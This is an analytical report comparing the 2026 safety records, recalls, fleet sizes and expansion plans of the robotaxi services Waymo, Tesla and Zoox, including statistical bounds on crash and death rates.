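The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver might want a different comparison. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, and that no suitable public data exist on taxis or human ride-hailing.

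*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving in four cities and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Against newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age and those features explain very little of the difference. The study doesn't separate out sober or professional drivers, though.

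Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The lack of freeway results is a clear gap. Waymo is also evaluating itself, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can check the calculations. Researchers have also reviewed the method for scientific journals. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has praised Waymo for releasing these data and said he hoped other companies would follow.

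### Tesla's crashes and miles

Tesla's Cybercabs crashed eight times in roughly their first two months of commercial service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Tesla has said that its robotaxis had driven one million miles without supervision by early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

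A rate of eight crashes per million miles would be meaningless because all eight crashes involved Cybercabs, while most of the miles were probably driven in Model Ys. Tesla drove almost all of those miles before commercial Cybercab rides began.

No figure is available for how far the Cybercabs have driven. TechRadar reports that Texas had 420 registered Tesla robotaxis in early September, including 45 Cybercabs. If those 45 had matched the average Waymo's daily mileage until 19 November, when Loynds's article appeared, they would have driven about 650,000 miles in total. Eight crashes would then be a rate of about 12 per million miles. If Tesla had quickly expanded the fleet to 200, the rate would be nearer 3. Waymo's Californian rate of 6.0 lies between the two, so we can't tell from the eight crashes which company's cars crash more often.

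Many of the miles in the Model Y record were driven with a human safety monitor aboard. A monitor can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so these miles tend to make the software look safer than it is. Assessing the driverless service would require Tesla to publish miles and crashes separately for rides with and without a monitor, and for each model.

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened the review on 9 October, and lists no crashes. The agency hasn't yet decided whether to grant the petition, which links to three videos, too few to show how common the problem is. But crash counts leave out speeding that doesn't cause a crash, which is still dangerous near a school.

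### Zoox's record

Zoox's total mileage has to be estimated. Funk and O'Neil report that more than half a million people had ridden in its vehicles by the end of July 2026. If those rides were like its rides in California, which averaged 1.2 passengers and 2.2 miles, and 59% of all miles were driven empty, Zoox had driven roughly 2 million miles. The estimate is rough because rides in Las Vegas may be longer or shorter.

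Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to Zoox's request for an exemption partly because the company had not provided detailed evidence that its vehicles were safe on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told reporters there was "no data behind the promises".

In April 2025 an empty Zoox vehicle collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas after wrongly predicting how the other driver would move. Zoox recalled its software the following month. It issued other recalls that year, including one because its vehicles could cross lane lines.

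The recall over heavy smoke followed an incident on 20 June 2026. According to 新浪汽车's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a CNBC report, smoke hid a fire scene in Las Vegas that emergency crews had not yet blocked off with cones. An empty Zoox drove in, tried to turn away, braked hard and stopped. Remote staff then directed it to reverse out. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no earlier incidents of the same kind.

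### How many miles a claim needs

Rare events take a long time to measure. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a company drives *n* miles without such a crash, it can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than:

upper bound on the rate = 3 / miles driven

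About 1.1 to 1.4 people have died per 100 million miles driven in the United States since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show a rate below 1.2, a company would need:

3 / (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million miles without a death

Less serious crashes are more common, so it takes far fewer miles to measure their rate. The first two rows use the human benchmarks from Waymo's study.

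| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million |

Tesla's million unsupervised miles would therefore be just enough to support a claim about injuries if none of its cars had been in an injury crash, but they are far too few to support a claim about deaths. The next table shows the highest death rate that would be consistent with each company's mileage, assuming no deaths.

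| | Driverless miles | Upper bound with no deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 1.1 per 100 million miles |
| Zoox, to July 2026 | Roughly 2 million | 150 per 100 million miles |
| Tesla, to early September 2026 | 1 million | 300 per 100 million miles |

The bound of 300 is high because a million miles is far too little driving to measure a death rate, not because Tesla's cars are likely to be 250 times as deadly as human drivers. Zoox's data is similarly limited. Even if each of its 105 vehicles drove as far as the average Waymo, the fleet would take more than 30 years to cover 250 million miles.

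Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, with one death in a crash involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. Counting that death changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and raises Waymo's upper bound to about 1.7 per 100 million miles. To show a rate below 1.2, Waymo would need a total of about 395 million miles with no further deaths.

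Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's much lower rate of serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it isn't proof.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones in 2026 began in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that the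 car had "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks.

Waymo identified two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. Waymo stopped freeway rides on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote staff's ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

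All the cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo said in its filing that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but public rides didn't return until the end of July. The 25 June date may refer to an earlier stage without ordinary passengers.

The fix didn't last. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, and Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. However, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described three cars entering a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. If these were the same cars, they entered before the change, so it isn't clear whether the second fix also failed.

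On 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Five days later the DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo continued rides on other streets and freeway testing with a human at the wheel.

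Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Together they apply to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said the freeway problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo had reportedly already released an update for the hand-signal problem.

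Waymo has to show the California DMV that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to the state's freeways. The agency has given no timeline. Waymo's excellent results on city streets don't show that its cars are safe on freeways, because a car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could kill workers, even if none has yet.

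The November freeway recall also covers the sixth-generation system, which the Ojai uses. The June recall excluded that system only because vehicles using it couldn't yet drive on freeways without a human, so their exclusion is not evidence that the newer system handled construction zones better.

### Whether lidar or vehicle design explains the difference

Waymo's low injury rate shows that a system with lidar, radar and cameras can do well, but not how much lidar contributes. Waymo also has different software from Tesla, more experience in its cities and its own rules about where and when to drive. Any of these could affect how often its cars crash.

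Zoox and Waymo both use lidar, so having lidar couldn't explain a large difference between their crash rates. The federal speed limits described earlier also kept Zoox's free rides to slower roads. Fewer serious injuries at those speeds would be weak evidence that its vehicle or sensors were better.

The recalls offer a little more insight, because they describe what went wrong. Several faults lay in the car's decisions and not its sensors:

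- On faster roads, a Waymo might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.
- A Waymo might stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains.
- In construction zones, Waymo's software sometimes gave priority to the wrong hazard.
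- In Las Vegas, a Zoox predicted another car's movement incorrectly.

Lidar can't prevent this kind of mistake. But recalls are a poor way to judge how useful a sensor is, because they record failures and not the crashes it helped avoid. Recall counts are also misleading, because a company with thousands of cars will find more rare faults than one with a few dozen.

Comparing the Cybercab with Waymo's cars in Austin would at least remove the difference between cities. Waymo has had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, against 3.25 for human drivers. Tesla would have to publish the Cybercab's miles and injury crashes, and researchers would have to account for its shorter operating hours and any difference in routes. Even then, they would be comparing two complete services. To isolate the effect of lidar, a company would have to test the same software design with and without it on the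 same roads.

The effect of the Ojai's design should be easier to measure, because Waymo can compare the Ojai with the Jaguar in the same cities. So far Waymo pools its vehicles and software versions, reasonably arguing that smaller groups would make the statistics less reliable. The published results therefore can't show whether the Ojai is safer than the Jaguar. The study also ends in June, only about a month after the Ojai's first public rides.

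There may soon be enough data for a limited comparison. If 300 Ojais had driven as much as the average Waymo from mid-August to early December, they would have covered about 6 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 23 injury crashes, and Waymos would have had about four at the fleet's average rate. A count near four would be strong evidence that the Ojai is safer than human drivers, but it would be far too small to show whether the Ojai is safer than the Jaguar.

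## How each company plans to grow its fleet

Waymo had about 4,500 driverless cars in November 2026, more than Tesla and Zoox combined, but most were Jaguars rather than Ojais. Tesla is adding vehicles fastest, though many of its newest Cybercabs may not be carrying passengers yet. Zoox had only 105 vehicles in the summer. Waymo prepares for each city by mapping it in detail, while Tesla hopes that software trained on its customers' cars will work almost anywhere. Zoox builds and runs everything itself but has started using Uber to find riders.

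### Fleets and service areas

The table gives the latest figures for each vehicle. None of the companies publishes ride totals by model.

| | Vehicles | Where the public can ride | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, all models | 4,488 (November) | 13 to 15 US metropolitan areas | About 357,000 rides a week in California (September) |
| Waymo Ojai | About 300 in service (August) | San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix (August) | – |
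| Tesla Cybercab | 1,107 on the Texas register (26 November) | Austin, Dallas | – |
| Tesla Model Y | 734 on the Texas register (17 November) | Texas, Florida and, with a human driver, the Bay Area | 558,000 driverless miles in the best week up to late October, both Tesla models |
| Zoox | 105 (July) | Las Vegas; free rides in San Francisco, Austin and Miami (summer) | Nearly 1 million passengers in total (November) |

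Tesla brought the Cybercab to Dallas in November. It offers only Model Ys in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Waymo planned to add the Ojai in Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego by the end of 2026 (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

Outlets' counts of Waymo's cities range from 13 to 15, perhaps because some treat neighboring cities as one area or include places where only invited riders can book. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in early September.

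Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for 1 September, which are shown below. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Vehicles | Service area, square miles | Vehicles per square mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 | 7.5 |
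| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 345 | 1.4 |
| Austin | More than 300 | More than 150 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 | 2.0 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |

The Bay Area and Los Angeles had about half of Waymo's cars. Several of its newer cities had only a few dozen each, so the number of cities is a poor measure of how much service Waymo provides.

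### What the Texas register counts

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) publishes the best official data on Tesla's fleet, because it now reports the number of vehicles each company has registered. Texas began enforcing its authorization rules on 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

In the first count of robotaxis in Texas, Tesla had 42 vehicles and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reported that Zoox had 35.

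Less than six months later, Tesla was ahead. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese technology report based on the register, gives the totals for 17 November.

| | 28 May | 17 November | Models on 17 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 42 | 1,507 | 773 Cybercabs, 734 Model Ys |
| Waymo | 577 | 1,321 | 874 Jaguars, 447 Ojais |

Tesla then registered another 285 Cybercabs on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, bringing the total to 1,107. IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026) attributes that figure to TxDMV data too.

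A company can register a vehicle before using it, and the register doesn't show where a vehicle operates or whether it has carried anyone. Hale (2026) points out in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Tesla maintains its own list and that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs.

Riders don't record every car they see, so 518 is a minimum. The figure also looks less bad given when Tesla registered the cars. Tesla had 573 Cybercabs on the register from late October until 17 November, then added more than 500 in ten days. If most of the cars riders logged were among the first 573, Tesla was using nearly all of that group and had not yet put most of the newer cars into service.

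Waymo had 447 Ojais on the Texas register in November, but the six cities where it had announced Ojai service by August are all outside Texas, so some of those vans may have been testing or waiting for a local launch.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's cars drove 3.90 million driverless miles a week from April to June. That was about 975 miles a week for each of its roughly 4,000 cars. At the same rate, about 570 cars could have driven the 558,000 miles that Tesla's whole network covered in its best week. Tesla either had far fewer cars in regular service than its later registrations suggest, or used each one less than Waymo did.

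### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo usually enters a city in stages. People first drive its cars around the planned service area while the sensors record the streets. Waymo turns the recordings into a detailed map of features such as lane edges, curbs, crosswalks and traffic lights. The automated system then drives with a specialist at the wheel who can take over. Once Waymo is satisfied, it removes the specialist and lets employees ride, then gradually opens the service to the public. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began admitting them to the service.

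Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a kind of memory that supplements the sensors. If glare hides a lane marking, the car still has a record of where the lane should be. The computer can also devote more processing to what has changed, such as a detour. But a map can't include a lane closure that began an hour ago, so the system has to prioritize cones and signs over the map when they conflict.

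The need to make and update detailed maps doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to Waymo's expansion at its present size, though critics argue that it will slow the company down. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five markets within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). That is roughly a sixth of the area it served at the start of September. The preparation took longer than a week, but Waymo was able to prepare several places at once.

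Waymo also wants to use one driving system in many vehicles. It is putting the Ojai's system into the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and in 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota to explore another vehicle. Some of the software, such as the part that recognizes cyclists, should need little change. But the sensors sit at different heights and angles on a van and a crossover, so engineers have to recalibrate them and check for new blind spots. They also have to adjust the controls to each vehicle's brakes, steering and size, and test the system in each vehicle on the road.

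If this works, experience from one model improves the others and Waymo doesn't depend on one carmaker, but a software fault can affect every model. The November freeway recall covered both the Jaguar's driving system and the Ojai's.

Other companies do much of the work at Waymo's depots. Under agreements announced in 2024 and 2025, Uber took on cleaning, repairs and charging in Austin and Atlanta, where riders book Waymo's cars through the Uber app. Moove took on similar work in Phoenix and Miami, as did the rental company Avis Budget in Dallas and Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive in Nashville. Waymo can therefore open in a city without hiring a whole local workforce, but it has to share some of the revenue.

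### Waymo's target of 20,000 cars

Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion it recently borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim goal is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Waymo's interim goal looks out of reach. The company had 4,488 driverless vehicles when it filed its recalls on 19 November, so it would have needed to add about 3,500 in six weeks to meet it. It had added only about 500 since May, when Quartz estimated the fleet at roughly 4,000.

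The larger goal requires about 15,500 more cars in a little over 13 months, or 1,150 a month. Zeekr shipped about 370 Ojais a month in the first seven months of 2026, so Waymo would need large numbers of the Hyundai. Paying for the cars is less of a problem, because 15,500 vehicles would cost about $1.9 billion even at the estimated $120,500 for an Ojai with the full tariff.

Waymo would also need places to use that many cars. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company is preparing about a dozen more US cities and plans to enter Canada and several countries in Europe and Asia. If each of those dozen cities started with 100 cars, the number Dallas had in September, they would take only 1,200 in total. Spreading 20,000 cars evenly over 27 US areas would put about 740 in each, more than any area except San Francisco and Los Angeles had in September.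 Most of the growth would therefore have to come from attracting many more riders in cities that Waymo already serves.

California's 357,000 weekly rides in September work out at about 170 per car, based on Bloomberg's estimates for the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Keeping 20,000 cars equally busy would take 3.4 million rides a week.

### Tesla's plan to learn from customers' cars

Tesla wants to avoid most of the preparation for each city. Its cars use cameras and an ordinary navigation map to work out lanes and junctions as they drive, and Tesla trains the software on data from cars it has sold. If the software learns to drive well in general, Tesla can start service in a new city by sending cars there and arranging charging and cleaning.

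Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to the supervised version of Full Self-Driving at the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). If each subscriber used it for 10 miles a day, Tesla could collect data from about 122 million miles of driving a week, over 30 times as many as Waymo's cars drive.

Those miles are most valuable for finding rare problems. If a certain kind of mistake happens once in 200,000 miles, a fleet driving 122 million miles a week would produce about 610 examples each week, while one driving 3.9 million would produce about 20. Tesla can't upload everything its cameras record, but it can collect clips of moments when drivers take over.

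So far, Tesla has restricted its robotaxis to defined service areas and expanded those areas step by step. In Dallas, its Model Ys had covered about 608,000 miles without a safety monitor by 18 October, according to IT之家, but they only began running around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat on 11 November. This caution shows that Tesla still wants evidence from a particular city before it relies on the software there, though it doesn't prove that Tesla needs detailed maps.

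Tesla's second advantage is manufacturing. Its Texas factory has a stated capacity of more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and Tesla plans to stop building the Cybertruck there by late summer 2027 to make room for more Cybercab production. It has also announced a €3 billion expansion in Berlin, including a plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year after production starts in 2029.

Musk has talked of two million Cybercabs in the United States. At 125,000 a year, building that many would take 16 years, even if none wore out.

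The third part of the plan is to use cars that Tesla doesn't own. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. Owners could then lend their cars to the ride service when they weren't using them. Cybercab buyers are supposed to be able to do this too, according to *特斯拉在得州注册Cybercab超1100辆* (DoNews, 2026), but that news item was automatically generated and its details may be unreliable.

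If 1% of the 1.74 million subscribers joined, Tesla would have another 17,400 cars, close to Waymo's target for 2027. But not all those cars could take part. Many subscribers live in countries where Tesla has no ride service, and on its October earnings call Tesla skipped a question about upgrades for HW3, an older in-car computer. Someone would also have to clean, charge and insure the cars that did join, and owners may want their cars at the same busy times as riders.

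### The "false summit" dispute

In August 2026, Waymo argued, without naming Tesla, that Tesla's route to driverless cars is a dead end. Level 2 software drives while a person supervises, and a Level 4 system needs no human driver within its operating domain. In its list of lessons, Waymo wrote that "simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit." A false summit looks like the top of a mountain but has a higher peak behind it.

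A car can have a good safety record with a driver supervising it even if its software is still far from safe on its own. Suppose the software would crash once every 20,000 miles without a driver, but an attentive driver prevents 99 out of 100 of those crashes. The supervised car would then crash because of the software only once every two million miles.

Tesla can avoid much of this by counting driver interventions instead of crashes. But interventions are a noisy measure, because drivers sometimes take over just because they are nervous, and they fail to notice some of the car's mistakes. After a driver takes over, Tesla also has to simulate what the car would have done next.

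Waymo also argues that a car on its own has to deal with situations that a supervisor would otherwise handle. If a police officer is waving traffic through a junction, for example, a supervisor may take control without thinking about it, while a driverless car has to interpret the gesture, ask for help or stop. Supervised miles therefore contain fewer examples of a car getting itself out of trouble.

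This is a fairly convincing argument that a company needs driverless miles before it can trust its system. But it doesn't support Waymo's stronger conclusion that software which began as driver assistance can never become safe. Tesla could use customers' cars for most of its training, then learn the rest from driverless robotaxis.

Waymo has long disliked driver assistance. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes a company statement explaining that people testing its early system became too comfortable and trusted it too much. Waymo abandoned the approach in 2013. The testers' behavior is a good reason to worry about inattentive drivers, but whether those drivers' cars produce useful data is a separate question.

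Waymo said cameras alone aren't enough and warned against systems in which one neural network turns raw images directly into steering commands. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) interprets both criticisms as aimed at Tesla. Waymo also uses large neural networks, but a separate system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive responsible for the post, told Axios that pure "end-to-end" systems had not met the company's safety standard.

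Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because standards based on years of driverless testing would favor the company that has done the most. The article also allows that rapid progress in AI may produce a faster route.

Tesla doesn't seem to have replied to the post directly. Its general answer is that its cars already drive without supervision. In July its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said its robotaxis had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to a column quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026). Even if there were no injuries at all, that is less than half the roughly 0.8 million miles needed to show a lower injury rate than human drivers.

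Tesla's total has since grown much larger and was approaching two million miles by the end of September, according to 苏. In October, Musk responded to a chart of driverless miles in Austin by writing that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla had driven 438,000 miles there in a week, compared with about 406,000 for Waymo.

As Lambert points out, the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average from April to June, and nationally Waymo was still driving about seven times as far. The Austin figure is still an achievement, and it makes it hard to defend the strongest reading of "false summit", that Tesla's approach can't produce a working driverless service. Mileage alone doesn't establish whether the service is as safe as Waymo's, because it doesn't count crashes or other failures.

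Waymo's problems complicate its case. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes its cars encountering new situations as the company expands. Even after more than 200 million driverless miles, they were not prepared for every freeway closure. A large fleet of customers' cars would probably at least encounter unusual places sooner.

### Zoox and the Uber app

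Zoox plans to own the vehicle, the software and the ride service. It can fix a problem with the doors, for example, without negotiating with a carmaker, but it also has to pay for everything and find its own customers.

On 16 November 2026, Zoox joined the Uber app in Las Vegas, giving up some control over finding customers. This was its first partnership with an outside ride-hailing app. According to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026), riders can't request a Zoox, but they may be assigned one when they book one of several standard services, such as UberX or Comfort. They can improve their chances by turning on autonomous rides in the app's preferences.

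The arrangement with Uber suits Zoox while its fleet is small. If no Zoox is nearby, or the destination is outside its area, Uber can send a human driver. Riders don't have to install a new app only to find no cars available. The arrangement would be less attractive for a larger fleet, because Uber controls the relationship with the rider and presumably takes a share of each fare. Uber also has alternatives to Zoox. The robotaxi company Motional was joining Uber in Las Vegas in December, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026).

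Zoox has concentrated on places in Las Vegas where visitors need short rides. It began carrying passengers between Harry Reid International Airport and the Strip on 3 September, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). Zoox and Uber have a multi-year agreement with MGM Resorts to set up pickup points and signs at MGM properties. In November, Zoox added downtown and the Arts District and extended its hours to run from 6 am to 3 am, Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) reports.

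Focal News reports that Zoox has carried nearly a million passengers and driven more than three million miles across its four cities. Zoox had carried more than half a million people by the end of July, so it averaged at most about 33,000 passengers a week between then and mid-November.

Zoox's next city is Los Angeles, where it planned to begin carrying employees, family and friends before the end of 2026 and to start commercial service in 2027, including through Uber. It still needs California's permission to charge fares.

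### Zoox's cap compared with its rivals' plans

Zoox's federal allowance of 2,500 vehicles a year would let it add up to 5,000 by the end of July 2028, only about 500 more than Waymo had in November 2026. Waymo plans to add about three times Zoox's maximum by the end of 2027. Tesla's factory could build 5,000 Cybercabs in 15 days at its stated capacity. Even at the pace of Texas registrations between late October and 26 November, about 530 in a month, Tesla would need only nine or ten months to register 5,000.

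Zoox also can't carry unused allowance into the next year. If it deployed 500 vehicles in the first year, it could add only 2,500 in the second, for a total of 3,000. To use its full first-year allowance by July 2027, it would have to grow from about 105 vehicles to 2,500, adding roughly 300 a month from December. A Nevada permit allows up to 1,000 robotaxis, so most of the 5,000 would have to operate in other states.

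With 105 vehicles, Zoox was using only about 4% of its first year's allowance.

### Past forecasts

Musk's forecasts about robotaxi numbers have been far too optimistic. His forecasts about the Cybercab itself have held up better.

| Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Tesla, October 2024: Cybercab production "probably" in 2026, at a price below $30,000 | Volume production began in April 2026; price $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription |
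| Tesla, 2025: 1,000 robotaxis within months | 42 on the Texas register in May 2026; 1,507 in November |
| Tesla, July 2025: service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas |
| Tesla, October 2026: Cybercab service in Dallas in November | Started in November |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans | About 4,500 vehicles of all models in November 2026 |

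The October 2024 forecast of 1,000 vehicles comes from a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*. Parameter described the forecast as unfulfilled in May.

Tesla predicted well when it mostly controlled the outcome, such as starting a production line or sending cars to another Texas city, but poorly when the forecast depended on software becoming safe enough by a certain date. Waymo didn't break a promise by missing its 2018 figures, since they were upper limits, but they show that buying cars was not the hard part for Waymo either.

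### What limits each company next

Waymo's most urgent problem is driving reliability, which led California to bar it from driverless freeway trips. Its next problem is demand, since nearly half of its miles in California had no rider aboard. Waymo appeared to have about 2,900 unused Ojais in August, so vehicle supply should not limit its growth for some months.

Six months of regular freeway rides without another pattern of cars entering closed lanes would be better evidence that Waymo had fixed the problem than the return of freeway service alone. After service last returned, at the end of July, its cars began entering closed lanes again about two months later. If the fleet grew while the share of empty miles fell back toward 40%, that would be a sign that demand was keeping up.

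Driving reliability is probably Tesla's main limit as well. Musk told investors in July that safety was the "constraint" on expansion, according to Liam Denning, a columnist quoted in DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026). Hundreds of registered Cybercabs have yet to carry passengers, so the supply of cars isn't what limits growth. Separately, the federal inquiry into the Cybercab's certification could stop the expansion even if the software worked perfectly.

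Tesla could soon have enough data to compare its safety with that of human drivers. At 558,000 driverless miles a week, it would cover ten million miles in about 18 weeks. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance on city streets like those in Waymo's study. If Tesla published a count well below 38 for the same distance, that would be good evidence that the safety limit no longer applied. The certification risk would end if NHTSA accepted Tesla's legal argument, or shrink for new cars if the agency removed the brake-pedal requirement.

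Zoox is limited mainly by how many vehicles it has. Its factory is eventually supposed to build more than 10,000 a year, its federal and Nevada permits allow for many more vehicles, and Uber should help it find riders. If Zoox began adding a few hundred vehicles a month, supply would no longer be the obvious constraint, but it would still need more state permits outside Nevada. The first paid ride in Los Angeles would show it had obtained the most demanding of these.
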